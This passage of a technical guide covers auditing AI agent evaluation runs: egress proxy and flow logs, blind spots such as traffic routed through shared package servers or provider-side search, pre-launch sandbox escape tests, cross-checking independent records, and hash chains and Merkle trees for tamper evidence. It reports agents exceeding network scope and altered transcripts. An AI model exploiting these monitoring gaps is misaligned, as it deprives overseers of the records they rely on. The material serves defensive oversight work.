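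The proxy also limits how many refusals it logs. Each of its two worker processes can record 1,000 refusals at once and 10 more per second. The worker adds a count of the rest to its next request line. Suppose an agent sends 50,000 forbidden requests in a minute, split evenly between the workers. The log would contain about 3,200 of them and a count of the other 46,800. The auditor would know that the agent had sent tens of thousands of forbidden requests, but not every address it had tried.

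Hawk's ordinary log command leaves these lines out, so whoever launched the run has to ask an operator for them. If the operator hasn't turned on the archive or another log collector, the lines are lost when the proxy's pod is deleted.

METR lists Java clients and ssh as examples of programs that may ignore the environment's proxy settings. Programs that ignore them can't reach any named site, and the proxy's log won't include their failed attempts because those attempts don't pass through it. A reader of the transcript may also mistake such a failure for a failure by the model.

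Hawk's traffic records are weakest for the runs with the most internet access. If an evaluator gives full internet access to a sandbox that runs on gVisor or has a GPU, Hawk uses no proxy and keeps no request log. Sandboxes at the standard setting don't use the proxy either.

Hawk can log network traffic while allowing access to the whole internet only if every task in the eval set explicitly requests a Nitro Sandbox and the deployment has the necessary route. The proxy then forwards each TCP connection without reading its contents, and logs the host, port and number of bytes.

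On that route, an auditor can't rely on the network details in the transcript. When the agent looks up an ordinary name, Hawk returns a stand-in address, even if the site doesn't exist, so searching a flow log for that address will find nothing. The route also accepts each connection before the proxy has reached the destination, so a port scan shows every port as open, whether or not it is.

### Traffic that leaves by another route

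A proxy for each sandbox records only the traffic that the sandbox sends directly. In the July incident, agents made the shared package server send internet requests on their behalf, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In such a case, a flow log contains one connection from the sandbox to the server and another from the server to the internet, linked only by their timing. When 500 runs use the server, timing isn't enough to identify which run caused a request.

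The service therefore has to log the run identifier with each outside request. It also needs its own short list of permitted destinations. A package server normally contacts a few known registries, so a connection to any other address is a reason to raise an alarm.

Traffic can also leave through the runner, which Hawk gives open internet access because the runner has to install packages and reach the model gateway. Inspect's web-search tool can send requests from the runner to outside search providers such as Tavily, Exa and Google. All 500 live runs share the runner's network address, so a flow log can't show which run made a search. Auditors can match searches to runs using the transcripts, which record each search as a tool call.

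Model providers also offer web search and code execution on their own servers. An evaluator's network rules don't apply there, and METR advises treating the use of such a tool as giving the model network access. If the model searches the web this way, the request comes from the provider's address, so a website's owner would complain to the provider. The evaluator's proxy and flow logs would contain only an ordinary model call.

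Evaluators can turn these tools on without realising it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect ai.tool*, Inspect's web-search tool enables every provider's built-in search unless the evaluator specifies an outside search company. A model could therefore search the web even when its sandbox has no network access. According to the institute's *Standard Tools*, some providers let the evaluator restrict the search, for example by listing the permitted sites for Grok.

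Hawk's gateway refuses these requests only if the operator has turned on the restriction and the eval set uses both the strict setting and restricted credentials. It then rejects web searches and any code-execution container with network access. It also rejects images and files given only as a web address or file ID, because the provider would have to fetch them from elsewhere. The error message doesn't mention the setting that would permit the request, because the model under test might read the message.

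When the restriction is off, the gateway can log each request made with restricted credentials that it would have refused with the restriction on. METR recommends searching for these log lines before turning the restriction on. The lines identify only the job, so the auditor still needs the transcripts to find the run.

### Reconciling one run's traffic

An auditor can check the proxy's log by comparing its byte counts with those at the network boundary. Hawk's proxy lists bytes only for connections that it forwards without reading, so suppose that run 117 had connected this way, with access to the whole internet. The auditor adds up the bytes in the proxy's log for the second attempt, then those in the flow log for the same period, counting only traffic between outside addresses and the private addresses of run 117's sandbox and proxy. The flow log has to come from a point before any address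 translation.

A flow log usually counts whole packets, while the proxy counts only the data inside them. The auditor therefore subtracts the packet headers, which take about 52 bytes each in this example:

remainder = flow log bytes − proxy log bytes − (packets × 52)

| | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Packets in the flow log | 240,000 | 450,000 |
| Bytes in the flow log | 38.0 MB | 664.0 MB |
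| Bytes in the proxy's log | 18.0 MB | 640.0 MB |
| Packet headers | 12.5 MB | 23.4 MB |
| Remainder | 7.5 MB | 0.6 MB |

The headers make a large difference on the sending side because the sandbox has to acknowledge the data it downloads. The unexplained received data is about 0.1% of the total, which a few resent packets could explain. But the 7.5 MB of unexplained sent data is about 40% of what the proxy logged.

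The auditor next compares the destinations in the two logs. Suppose the flow log shows 7.3 MB going to one outside address between 15:20 and 15:31, and the proxy's log has no connection to it. The source address narrows down the cause:

- If the traffic came from the proxy's address, it went through the proxy, and the log has lost the record. The run may have stayed within its limits, but its network record is incomplete.
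- If it came from the sandbox's address, the sandbox had a way around the proxy. The evaluator should stop the eval set, because the other runs probably have the same opening.

Before drawing either conclusion, the auditor should check when each pod started and stopped. Flow logs add up traffic over intervals, often of a minute or more, so a new pod that reuses an address can appear to have sent the previous pod's last bytes. A negative remainder usually means the flow log is missing records or the two logs cover slightly different periods.

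A remainder near zero shows that the two logs record nearly the same amount of traffic. It doesn't show that the traffic was harmless, and it doesn't cover anything the model did on its provider's servers.

When only one site is named, as in run 117's actual configuration, Hawk's log has no byte counts to compare, but the auditor can still check that the flow log contains no outside address except that site's. Kata sandboxes are another possible source of byte counts, because the software around each one records every byte that crosses the virtual machine's boundary. The auditor would have to subtract the bytes from command output and from files that the runner copies in or out.

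### Checks before launch

In 2026, misconfigured environments gave models unintended internet access. On August 31, Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and asked each one to commit to them. The practices apply in full to cybersecurity evaluations in which the organisation uses its own sandboxes, agents or evaluation software. Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

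By default, these evaluations must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's own interface, with the access keys kept outside the environment. The partner should verify this setup before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

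Before the evaluation, the partner has the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and the model has no internet access. Ideally, the test runs inside a second sandbox and lasts a long time, because the evaluation may give the model thousands of attempts. The partner also confirms that each challenge is solvable in principle, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

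Every prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. During the run, a monitor given the permitted scope tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

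Anthropic's practices require verification but don't specify a test. Hawk runs no automatic probe before launch, so METR tells evaluators to check the final network settings for any site, address range or wildcard they didn't intend to allow. When a sandbox uses the egress proxy, the usual list of permitted sites is empty, which evaluators could mistake for no network access. The actual list is in the proxy's network policy.

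METR also recommends launching one small run first. A successful start at the strict setting shows that Hawk's controls are on, but the evaluator may still have named the wrong sites. Hawk matches names exactly, and a download from Hugging Face, for example, needs two extra host names. If the evaluator leaves them out, the download fails inside the run and Hawk reports no error.

A test from inside the sandbox covers more than a reading of the settings. The evaluator needs a test server on the public internet and a script that runs in place of the agent. These are suitable tests for run 117's configuration:

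| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fetch a page from the permitted site | Succeeds, and the proxy's log has a line with the run's UUID |
| Send a POST request to the permitted site | The proxy refuses it and logs the refusal |
| Fetch a page from the test server by name | The proxy refuses it, and the server receives nothing |
| Connect to the test server's address without using the proxy, over TCP and UDP | The server receives nothing |
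| Connect to another run's sandbox | Fails |
| Contact the cloud's metadata service, which can give out credentials | Fails |

The evaluator should rely on the test server's log, because some of Hawk's sandboxes accept connections that never reach their destination. A script that checked only whether a connection opened would wrongly report internet access.

The test also has to run while the agent's network rules are in force. In Harbor, another evaluation framework, each task can have public access, no network access or a list of permitted hosts. According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, the agent's setting applies while the agent runs but not during its setup, so a script that ran during setup would test the wrong rules. Hawk creates new network rules for each retry, so the evaluator should repeat the test for every attempt and store the results with the attempt number.

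Finally, the evaluator can practice tracing an outside complaint to the run that caused it. One of several hundred simultaneous runs sends a request to the test server, under a configuration that permits it. The evaluator gives the staff only the time, public address and source port, as an outsider would, and asks them to identify the run. The staff then try again without the port. If they can't find the run, the evaluator can work out which log or field is missing and add it before the eval set starts.

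## Recording a run so that gaps and changes show

Tracing a practice complaint tests whether staff can find a run, but not whether the logs they search are complete and unaltered. Run 117's transcript could lack its last forty minutes and still look finished. To detect such a gap, an auditor needs records of the run from several separate programs and a way to check that nobody has altered them.

### Independent records of a run

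Five programs can each record a different part of a run:

| Record | Written by | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The runner | Prompts, model outputs, tool calls and their results | Programs that keep working in the background after a command returns |
| Model request log | The model gateway | Each model call, with the model and token counts | Everything between model calls |
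| Process record | The host machine, or a security sensor on it | The programs that started in the sandbox | Why the agent started them |
| Proxy log | The egress proxy | Requests to permitted sites | Traffic that takes another route |
| Scheduler events | Kubernetes | When each sandbox started and stopped, and often why | Everything inside the sandbox |

The agent controls its sandbox, so it can influence anything produced there, including command output and log files. The records in the table are more reliable evidence because they come from outside the sandbox. The runner also writes the transcript outside the sandbox, but much of the transcript's text comes from inside. If a command prints "all tests passed", the transcript is good evidence that the runner received those words but weak evidence that the tests passed.

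The transcript can also have gaps or alterations. UK AISI lists a bug fix in Inspect that stops agent commands from bypassing transcript recording. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the value of a second record with an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's log passes every check for tampering and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The company's mail gateway lists four, a discrepancy that nobody could find from the agent's log alone. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

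Zhao also proves that this problem is general. Suppose an agent sends two emails and logs both. Now suppose it also sends a third and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so any test that reads only the log must return the same result and can't establish that the log is complete. A single confirmed action missing from the log is enough to show that it is incomplete.

Evaluators probably lack the process record more often than any other. Hawk can install CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security sensor, on the machines that host sandboxes. But METR warns that Falcon versions up to 7.30 detect nothing on the newer kernel that Hawk's gVisor and Nitro Sandbox machines use. The most isolated runs could therefore have an empty process record that looks clean.

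A record is independent only if other programs can't write to it. METR advises operators to let only the gateway write to the gateway's log, because some of Amazon's standard permission sets let a program write to every log in the account. All five records come from the evaluator, so an auditor checking whether the evaluator is honest also needs a source the evaluator doesn't control, such as the model provider's usage records.

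### What Inspect stores for each sample

Inspect's log covers the start, course and end of each sample, according to UK AISI:

- **Start:** the input, the target answer, the setup script, the names of the files that Inspect copied into the sandbox, and the sandbox type.
- **Course:** the messages, the events in order, the tokens used by each model, and any switch to a fallback model.
- **End:** the final output and state, the scores, the start and end times, and the error or limit that stopped the sample.

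When a limit stops a sample, the log records the type of limit, its value and a reason. Investigators had no such information about the many OpenAI agents that stopped at the same moment on July 12.

The log also records total time and working time separately. Working time excludes most of the time spent waiting for rate limits, retries and human approvals. If run 117 timed out after two hours but had only 50 minutes of working time, the model probably didn't cause the timeout. The recorded working time can be too low, because Inspect doesn't count some work that continues during a wait.

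The events contain model calls in Inspect's own format. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, according to UK AISI's guide to log files. To keep them all, an evaluator has to turn on the "log-model-api" option before the run.

Logs can become very large because an agent normally resends the whole conversation with each model call. If an agent makes 300 calls and adds 10 KB of text each time, storing every request in full takes about 450 MB, although the conversation is only 3 MB. Inspect stores repeated messages once and refers back to them. Together with better compression, this has made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller and has shrunk logs of longer tasks even more. An auditor who reads the events has to set Inspect to fill in the references, or parts of the text will appear only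 as placeholders.

### What the model gateway keeps

Hawk's gateway has three log settings, which METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* and its security guide describe:

| Setting | What the gateway keeps | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No traffic log | Nothing |
| Summary (the default) | The user, model, token counts, message sizes, estimated cost, and labels for the job, test and sample | That a call took place, and how large it was |
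| Full | Also the raw requests and responses, up to a size limit | What the model received and returned |

At the full setting, an auditor can compare the model's original response with the version in the transcript. The archive is sensitive, though. The gateway removes known credentials from the headers and from one standard field, but it doesn't search the rest of the text for secrets.

The gateway records each call directly, but it gets the sample's UUID from a header that the runner adds, so the log is strong evidence that a call took place and weaker evidence of which run made it. With Hawk's restricted credentials, the job's identifier comes from a signed permission instead, so a runner can't assign its calls to another job.

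Users can also bypass the gateway by giving an eval set their own provider key. The gateway then has no record of those calls, so the provenance record needs to include which route the run used.

### When two records disagree

Accountants test a set of books in two ways, checking that every recorded event happened and that no event was left out. Zhao applies both tests to agents. For run 117, the auditor checks that the gateway recorded each model call in the transcript, then checks that the transcript includes every call the gateway recorded.

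Hawk can count a sample's events by type without downloading the transcript. In METR's example, a sample has 4,210 events, including 312 model calls and 598 tool calls. If the gateway recorded 340 model calls for that sample, the auditor has to account for the other 28. These may all be failed calls that the runner retried, so the auditor needs to match individual calls as well as compare totals.

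| Disagreement | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| The gateway has a call that the transcript lacks | The transcript lost an event, an earlier attempt made the call, or another program used the run's label |
| The transcript has a call that the gateway lacks | Inspect reused a stored answer, the gateway lost a record, or the call went directly to the provider |
| A program started that no tool call explains | A background program started it, or the transcript is incomplete or altered |
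| Kubernetes replaced the sandbox, but the transcript has no error | The transcript lacks an attempt |

Most of these disagreements will have innocent causes. Their value is that they tell the auditor where to look.

Records are hard to match if they leave out the details of an action. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. If two logs each contain a "send email" entry at 14:10, the entries could refer to different emails.

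Traces can help with the matching. According to METR's *Distributed Tracing*, Hawk makes all its traces searchable by default, but operators can reduce the searchable share.

### Finding missing events

A **sequence number** is the simplest check. The logging program numbers each run's events separately, as they happen. If the numbers go from 412 to 415, two events are missing.

Hawk also numbers events, but its numbers can't show whether any are missing. While a test is running on one model, all its samples share one numbering, so gaps within a sample are normal. A sample with 471 events can have numbers from 197 to over 246,000. After the sample finishes, Hawk imports it from the log file and renumbers its events consecutively from 0, even if the log file lacks some events.

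Sequence numbers also can't reveal events missing from the end, because a record that stops at 412 has no gap. **Start and end markers** solve this if the end marker includes the total number of events. Inspect's trace log does something similar for single actions, writing an "enter" line when an action begins and an "exit" line when it ends. An "enter" without an "exit" means the action is still going on if the run is live, or that the action or the record stopped partway if the run has finished.

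A **heartbeat** is a short entry that a program writes at regular intervals, even when nothing else is happening. It lets an auditor tell a quiet run from an incomplete record. If the runner writes one every 30 seconds, run 117's second attempt, which lasted 70 minutes, should have about 140. If the last heartbeat is at 15:10 but Kubernetes stopped the sandbox at 15:50, the transcript is missing the final 40 minutes.

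Heartbeats also make it possible to trigger an alarm when they stop. METR's alarms for the copying of gateway records into Hawk's database go off when a record is malformed, a batch fails, copying falls behind or delivery fails. They don't go off when there is no traffic, which avoids false alarms on an idle system, but it means they wouldn't detect a gateway that had stopped logging.

A program that leaves out data should record what it omitted. Hawk's proxy counts the log lines it skips. Hawk's database leaves out any event value larger than 64 MiB, but it records which value is missing, and the original log file still has it.

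The same checks apply to whole runs. Inspect's log records how many samples were planned and how many completed without error. If an operator ends a test early, the log also records how many samples reached a result. For model B, an auditor can see that only 940 of the 1,000 planned runs are present.

An Inspect log can have the status "success" even if some samples never finished, so the auditor has to check how each sample ended. After a crash, Inspect can rebuild a log from the samples it had already saved and a temporary database. It normally marks unfinished samples so that they run again, but an operator can instead record them as deliberately terminated. Inspect then gives the log the status "success" if every expected sample has a final result.

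### Clocks on different machines

The five records come from several machines, whose clocks rarely agree exactly. If each clock could be wrong by up to a second, an auditor can't tell from the records which of two events came first unless their recorded times differ by more than two seconds.

An auditor can estimate the difference between two clocks from any exchange that both machines recorded. Suppose the runner and gateway log these times for one model call:

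| Event | Machine | Time on its clock |
|---|---|---|
| Request leaves | Runner | 14:50:00.000 |
| Request arrives | Gateway | 14:50:02.030 |
| Reply leaves | Gateway | 14:50:12.030 |
| Reply arrives | Runner | 14:50:10.060 |

The gateway's clock was 2.030 seconds ahead at the first step and 1.970 seconds ahead at the second, an average of 2.000 seconds. The two journeys across the network took 0.060 seconds in total, so this estimate can't be wrong by more than half of that, or 0.030 seconds. Computers that set their clocks over the internet use the same calculation.

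Run 117 makes hundreds of model calls, so the auditor can repeat the estimate throughout the run and notice if a clock drifts or jumps. It's best to keep the original times in the logs and store the correction separately, because a later auditor may find a better one.

### Stopping or continuing when logging fails

A program that can't write to its log has to either stop or continue without it. Hawk's egress proxy refuses a request if the log write for that request fails, while Inspect continues when a hook fails.

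A run should stop when an action could affect someone outside the evaluation, such as a request to a public website, and no record would show it. A runner that can't save its transcript should also stop, because the run would keep costing money and nobody could check its score.

Letting runs continue is right when staff can rebuild the missing record or another record covers the same events. For example, if Hawk's database is unavailable, the batches of gateway records it can't accept go into a queue, and operators insert them later. In the meantime, the gateway's own log has the records. Stopping 500 live runs, each about halfway through its two hours, would lose about 500 hours of work without saving any evidence.

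When a log fails, it's often enough to block only the kind of action it records. If the proxy's log fails, run 117's agent can keep editing and testing code while its web requests wait. A local buffer can also cover a short outage, but the evaluator has to decide beforehand what happens when it's full. A program that continues without logging should record when the gap began and ended and how many entries were lost.

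Leaving out interrupted runs can also distort scores. An outage is more likely to hit a six-hour run than a ten-minute one, so the longest tasks get too little weight. The evaluator should rerun the interrupted samples and report how many there were.

### Hash chains

The checks so far find missing events. Finding changed ones requires hashes, like those in the provenance record. A *hash chain* links each entry in a log to the one before it. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses for agents' tool calls, each entry's hash comes from three things:

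hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that produces 32 bytes. If someone changes entry 50 in a log of 4,210, its hash no longer matches its contents. If they recalculate that hash, entry 51 no longer matches, and so on to the end. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* starts from the first entry and reports where the chain breaks and whether the cause is a gap in the entry numbers, a wrong link to the previous entry or changed contents.

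Someone with full control of the log could replace all of it, including every hash. The new chain would be internally consistent, but its last hash would differ from the original's. An auditor can detect the replacement only by comparing it with a copy of the original last hash, stored where that person can't change it. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the copy in storage that blocks overwriting, or in a public log.

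*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, long before AI agents. Schneier and Kelsey later designed logs in which an attacker who takes over the machine can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. Evaluators need the same protection when an agent might gain control of a machine that keeps logs.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain suits one run's events but is slow for checking one transcript among many. To confirm that a transcript belongs to a chain, an auditor needs a hash for every later transcript. In a chain of 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic searched, those hashes would average about 7.7 GB.

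A *Merkle tree* needs far less. For four transcripts, it works like this:

1. A program hashes each transcript, which gives A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single hash for all four, called the *root*.

Suppose an auditor has the root and the third transcript. The evaluator supplies D and AB, which together are the *inclusion proof*. The auditor hashes the transcript to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root, the transcript is the one that went into the tree. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three transcripts, which may be confidential.

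Doubling the number of transcripts adds only one hash to the proof:

| Transcripts | Hashes in the proof | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 4,000 | 12 | 384 bytes |
| 481 million | 29 | 928 bytes |

Twelve are enough for 4,000 runs because 2¹² is 4,096, and 29 are enough for 481 million because 2²⁹ is about 537 million.

Crosby and Wallach applied such trees to tamper-evident logs in 2009. According to *Right to History* (2026), they showed that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB. The hashes alone would take under 1 KB at 32 bytes each, so the proof evidently includes other data.

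As the log grows, the auditor also has to check that new entries haven't replaced old ones. Suppose the evaluator adds two transcripts, E and F, to the first four. The new root is the hash of the old root and EF, the combined hash of E and F. The evaluator supplies EF as a *consistency proof*, and the auditor hashes it with the old root. If the result equals the new root, the first four transcripts are unchanged. For other tree sizes the proof may need more hashes, but it stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

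### Giving the root to someone else

Certificate Transparency uses both kinds of proof on a large scale. Browsers use a website's certificate to confirm they have reached the right site, so a wrongly issued certificate lets an impostor pass as that site. Certificate Transparency, whose second version is specified in RFC 9162, puts certificates in public logs where site owners can find ones they didn't request. Each log signs its root together with the time and the number of entries. Anyone who keeps an old root can later check that no earlier entries have been changed or removed.

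An evaluator can do the same by sending each root to another party, such as a partner organisation or a public log. The root doesn't reveal the contents of the transcripts. *NovaFabric* also obtains a signed timestamp from a separate service, which shows that the record existed by a certain time. The recipients should compare their roots, because otherwise an evaluator could give each of them a different version.

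This protection starts only when the root leaves the evaluator's control. If the evaluator sends a root every hour, someone could change a transcript undetected during its first hour. In the 4,000-run example, sending one every hour for 16 hours produces 16 roots, or 512 bytes.

### False and missing records

A Merkle tree can show that a record changed after the evaluator published the tree's root, but not that the record was correct in the first place. If a faulty scorer gives run 117 a pass and that score goes into the tree, the wrong score will still match the published root.

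It can't show that the log is complete either. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a public blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives every event.

In an experiment that Zhao cites, *Hearsay* (2026), Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log outside the software detected all 28. An evaluator who can make only one improvement should therefore add an independent record rather than hashes.

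An evaluator could drop whole runs with embarrassing results, and the tree of the remaining runs would still pass every check. Publishing a root for the planned runs at launch makes this harder. The tree under that root would contain the 4,000 UUIDs and a hash of each run's provenance record. At the end, every UUID needs a final record, even if only to note that the run crashed.

### Recording corrections

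Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change a result. Suppose a reviewer finds that the hidden test for run 117 was faulty and the agent's repair was correct. Changing the score from 0 to 1 raises model B's average by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who later compares the new average with a published one needs to know why they differ.

Inspect's function for editing scores keeps the original value and every later one. The reviewer can attach their name and a reason. Inspect also adds an event to the sample's history and recalculates the average.

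A reviewer can also *invalidate* a run, for example because another run contaminated it. The log then contains the time of the invalidation and can include the author and reason. An eval set automatically reruns the sample the next time it executes. The function that reverses an invalidation doesn't accept a name or reason, so the evaluator needs to record those elsewhere.

Inspect's editing functions add entries to these histories without overwriting earlier ones. But saving an edit rewrites the log file, and a different program with access to the file could write anything to it. The author's name is also just text that the editor supplies. Hawk provides a partial check, because its server logs the action, the administrator and the run's recorded owner when an administrator edits another person's run.

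The evaluator can keep the history verifiable by leaving the original log in the Merkle tree and adding the corrected log as a new entry that includes the original's hash. An auditor can then check both versions, see which came first and recalculate the average from either one. Recalculating can require running code that the log names. Inspect doesn't run that code unless the user marks the log as trusted, so an outside auditor should leave that setting off until they have read the code.

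## How long to keep records and who may read them

Complete, tamper-evident records are no use to an auditor if the pipeline deletes them before anyone asks a question. How long to keep them depends on the detection lag and on the time investigators then need:

retention period > detection lag + investigation time

How long to keep records depends partly on how long an investigation takes, because investigators learn which records they need as they go, while logs keep expiring. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident only in August, weeks after it started looking.

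### Two known lags

The fourth incident took place in January. Anthropic gives only the months, so the lag was at most 242 days, from January 1 to August 31. METR's agreement to investigate runs for an initial eight weeks, so the records had to last up to 298 days in total. The earliest of the other runs took place in April, and Anthropic found them by July 24, at most 114 days later. Adding the same eight weeks gives 170 days.

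These runs didn't take place on Hawk, but Hawk's documented periods show how a typical set-up would have coped. They come from METR's *Configuration Reference* and its security guide:

| Record | How long it lasts | Long enough for April (170 days)? | Long enough for January (298 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of runners and sandboxes, including the egress proxy's log | 14 days by default | No | No |
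| Service logs, including who read which transcript | 14 days by default | No | No |
| Old versions of deleted or overwritten transcripts | 90 days by default | No, if someone deleted them soon after the run | No, if someone deleted them soon after the run |
| Raw text of model calls, if the operator stores it | Readable through Hawk for 180 days, then in deep archive | Yes | Only from the archive |
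| METR's own flow logs | 365 days | Yes | Yes |
| Model gateway's traffic log | No expiry by default | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts | Until someone erases them | Yes | Yes |

An archive keeps the logs of runners and sandboxes for 14 days. Without it, they would disappear about an hour after a job finished. The default retention period for flow logs was also 14 days in an older version of METR's documentation.

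Keeping records for a year covers the January case with 67 days to spare. A year is a minimum, though, because detection lags are known only for incidents that somebody found. If an organisation deletes everything after 90 days, it will never discover an incident that is 200 days old, and its average detection lag will look misleadingly short.

Keeping logs for fourteen days is too short even for some ordinary break-ins. In March 2026, an attacker stole one of METR's access keys for public models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR (2026) explains that the traffic didn't stand out because its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious errors from large evaluations. A 14-day log would have lost the first week of activity by the end.

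### The shortest-lived record limits the audit

An audit that needs several records can go back only as far as the one that expires first. Suppose a website's owner complains about run 117 after 60 days. On a Hawk deployment with default settings, the transcript and the gateway's log of model calls still exist, but the egress proxy's log expired six weeks earlier. The auditor can read what the agent asked for and what its tools returned, but can't independently check what the run reached over the network and what data left, which is the fourth of the six questions.

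If you keep flow logs for a year but the record of which sandbox had which private address expires after 14 days, you can trace traffic from the other 351 days to an address but not to a sandbox.

The simplest remedy is to copy the short-lived records when a run ends. A program can select the proxy log lines with run 117's UUID, add the addresses and start and stop times of the run's sandboxes, and store these records with the transcript so that they are kept as long as it is.

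### What a year of records costs

The example eval set has 4,000 runs and produces 80 GB of transcripts. Running one such set a week produces 208,000 runs and 4.16 TB of transcripts a year. Connection logs, at the household rate used earlier, add about 86 GB a year, or 2%.

Cloud providers charge less for storage that is slower or more expensive to read. *Hot* storage is for data in regular use, *cold* storage charges more for each read, and data in most *archive* storage takes hours to retrieve. groundcover, a monitoring company, lists these prices per GB per month:

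| Tier | Amazon | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | A year of transcripts, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | $0.023 | $0.0184 | $0.020 | $77–96 |
| Warm | $0.004 | $0.010 | $0.010 | $17–42 |
| Cold | $0.0036 | $0.0036 | $0.004 | $15–17 |
| Archive | $0.00099 | $0.002 | $0.001 | $4–8 |

The cheaper tiers have minimum storage periods, such as 180 days for Amazon's deep archive and 365 days for Google's. Anyone who deletes a file sooner still pays for the full period. Reading data back costs extra.

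At this scale, storage is too cheap to justify deleting transcripts. Ten years of them, about 42 TB, would cost $41 a month in Amazon's archive. The choice of storage tier matters more to a large developer. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged 20 MB each, they would take up 9.6 PB and cost about $221,000 a month in hot storage, or $9,500 in the archive.

Keeping network logs for only a short time saves even less. A worked example in Infracost's *Amazon Cloudwatch* prices storage in Amazon's logging service at about 3 cents per GB per month, so storing a year of connection logs would cost under $3 a month. Amazon also charges for taking the logs in, but that charge is the same however long they are kept. The security blog Barking Iguana recommends the logging service for recent data that people search often and ordinary file storage for the archive.

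The raw text of model calls is the exception. In the earlier example, one run with 300 calls produced 450 MB of it. At that size, a year of weekly eval sets would produce about 94 TB before compression, 22 times as much as the transcripts. Hot storage for it would cost about $2,150 a month.

### What to keep in full and what to index

Moving old records to a cheaper tier keeps them available for later searches. According to the UK Ministry of Justice's *S3/Cloudwatch Logs*, the ministry's hosting platform moves its audit logs of cloud activity to cheaper storage after 90 days and to an archive after a year, and deletes them after two years. An evaluator could use a similar schedule:

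| Record | Form | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, scores and provenance records | Full | At least a year within quick reach, then archive |
| Proxy, flow and address translation logs | Full | As long as the transcripts |
| Gateway's record of each model call | Full details; raw text only for high-risk runs | As long as the transcripts |
| Processor and memory readings | Full at first, then the mean and peak for each run | 90 days in full |
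| Log of who read the records | Full | As long as the transcripts |
| Index | One row per run | As long as any of the records |

The index makes an old archive searchable. Each row has the run's UUID, launcher, model, image digests, start and stop times, sandbox addresses, the shared services and outside hosts it contacted, and the storage location of each record. The row should also include the result of the launch test for internet access. At 2 KB a row, the index for 208,000 runs takes up about 416 MB, so it can stay in hot storage indefinitely.

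The full text of the records has to be kept along with the index, because an index only supports searches that someone anticipated. At OpenAI, the search that worked best was for the message board's location, which nobody would have made a column for beforehand.

Searching a year of transcripts for a simple pattern would take about 208 processor-hours. METR measured 41 to 51 processor-hours per terabyte for this kind of search, and Hawk's planning figure is 50. Hawk can split the search across 16 workers with 30 processors each, which would finish in about 26 minutes if the files don't first have to be restored from an archive. Having a model read every transcript would take far longer and cost far more.

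### Why not keep everything for everyone

Detailed records also do the most harm if they leak. Transcripts can contain passwords and access tokens, including ones an agent stole. They can also hold other people's data, such as rows from a hacked company's database that appeared in the tool results. The gateway's traffic log contains each caller's email address, network address and browser or program details, and by default it never expires.

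Some material is confidential for commercial reasons. An outside evaluator may have transcripts from an unannounced model. Many developers also hide their models' raw reasoning, partly because competitors could train on it.

Transcripts can also spoil a benchmark, because they contain the tasks and often working solutions. If they end up in a future model's training data, that model's score may partly reflect memorization. Some benchmarks include a unique string in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but this works only if developers apply the filter and every copy keeps the string.

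METR sorts its data into four categories of increasing sensitivity: published data, results from public models, results that involve private models or hidden reasoning, and highly sensitive information such as a model's architecture or a company's internal incidents. It puts results from models with their safeguards disabled in the third category, so many cybersecurity evaluations produce sensitive transcripts even when the model is public.

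Such a scheme depends on correct labels. In May 2026, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was meant to contain nothing above the second category, but someone had put third-category data in it by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any unpublished data. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, so that one misconfigured service can't expose both.

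### Access by group and a log of reads

In Hawk, a person's groups determine which results they can read. If a run used model B and a task from a restricted code repository, a reader must be in both the group for model B and the group for that repository. METR lets administrators override checks on who owns a run, but not checks on model groups.

Hawk's server logs each request with the reader's identity and the eval set or sample involved. For a transcript search, it also records up to 256 characters of the search term. When someone requests a file download, the server records only that it issued a link. Anyone with the link can use it until it expires, after 15 minutes or an hour, so the log doesn't show who downloaded the file or whether anyone did.

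These read logs also expire after 14 days by default. If an evaluator discovers in August that sensitive transcripts were exposed in May, it needs the May log to find out who read them. The retention rule therefore applies to read logs too.

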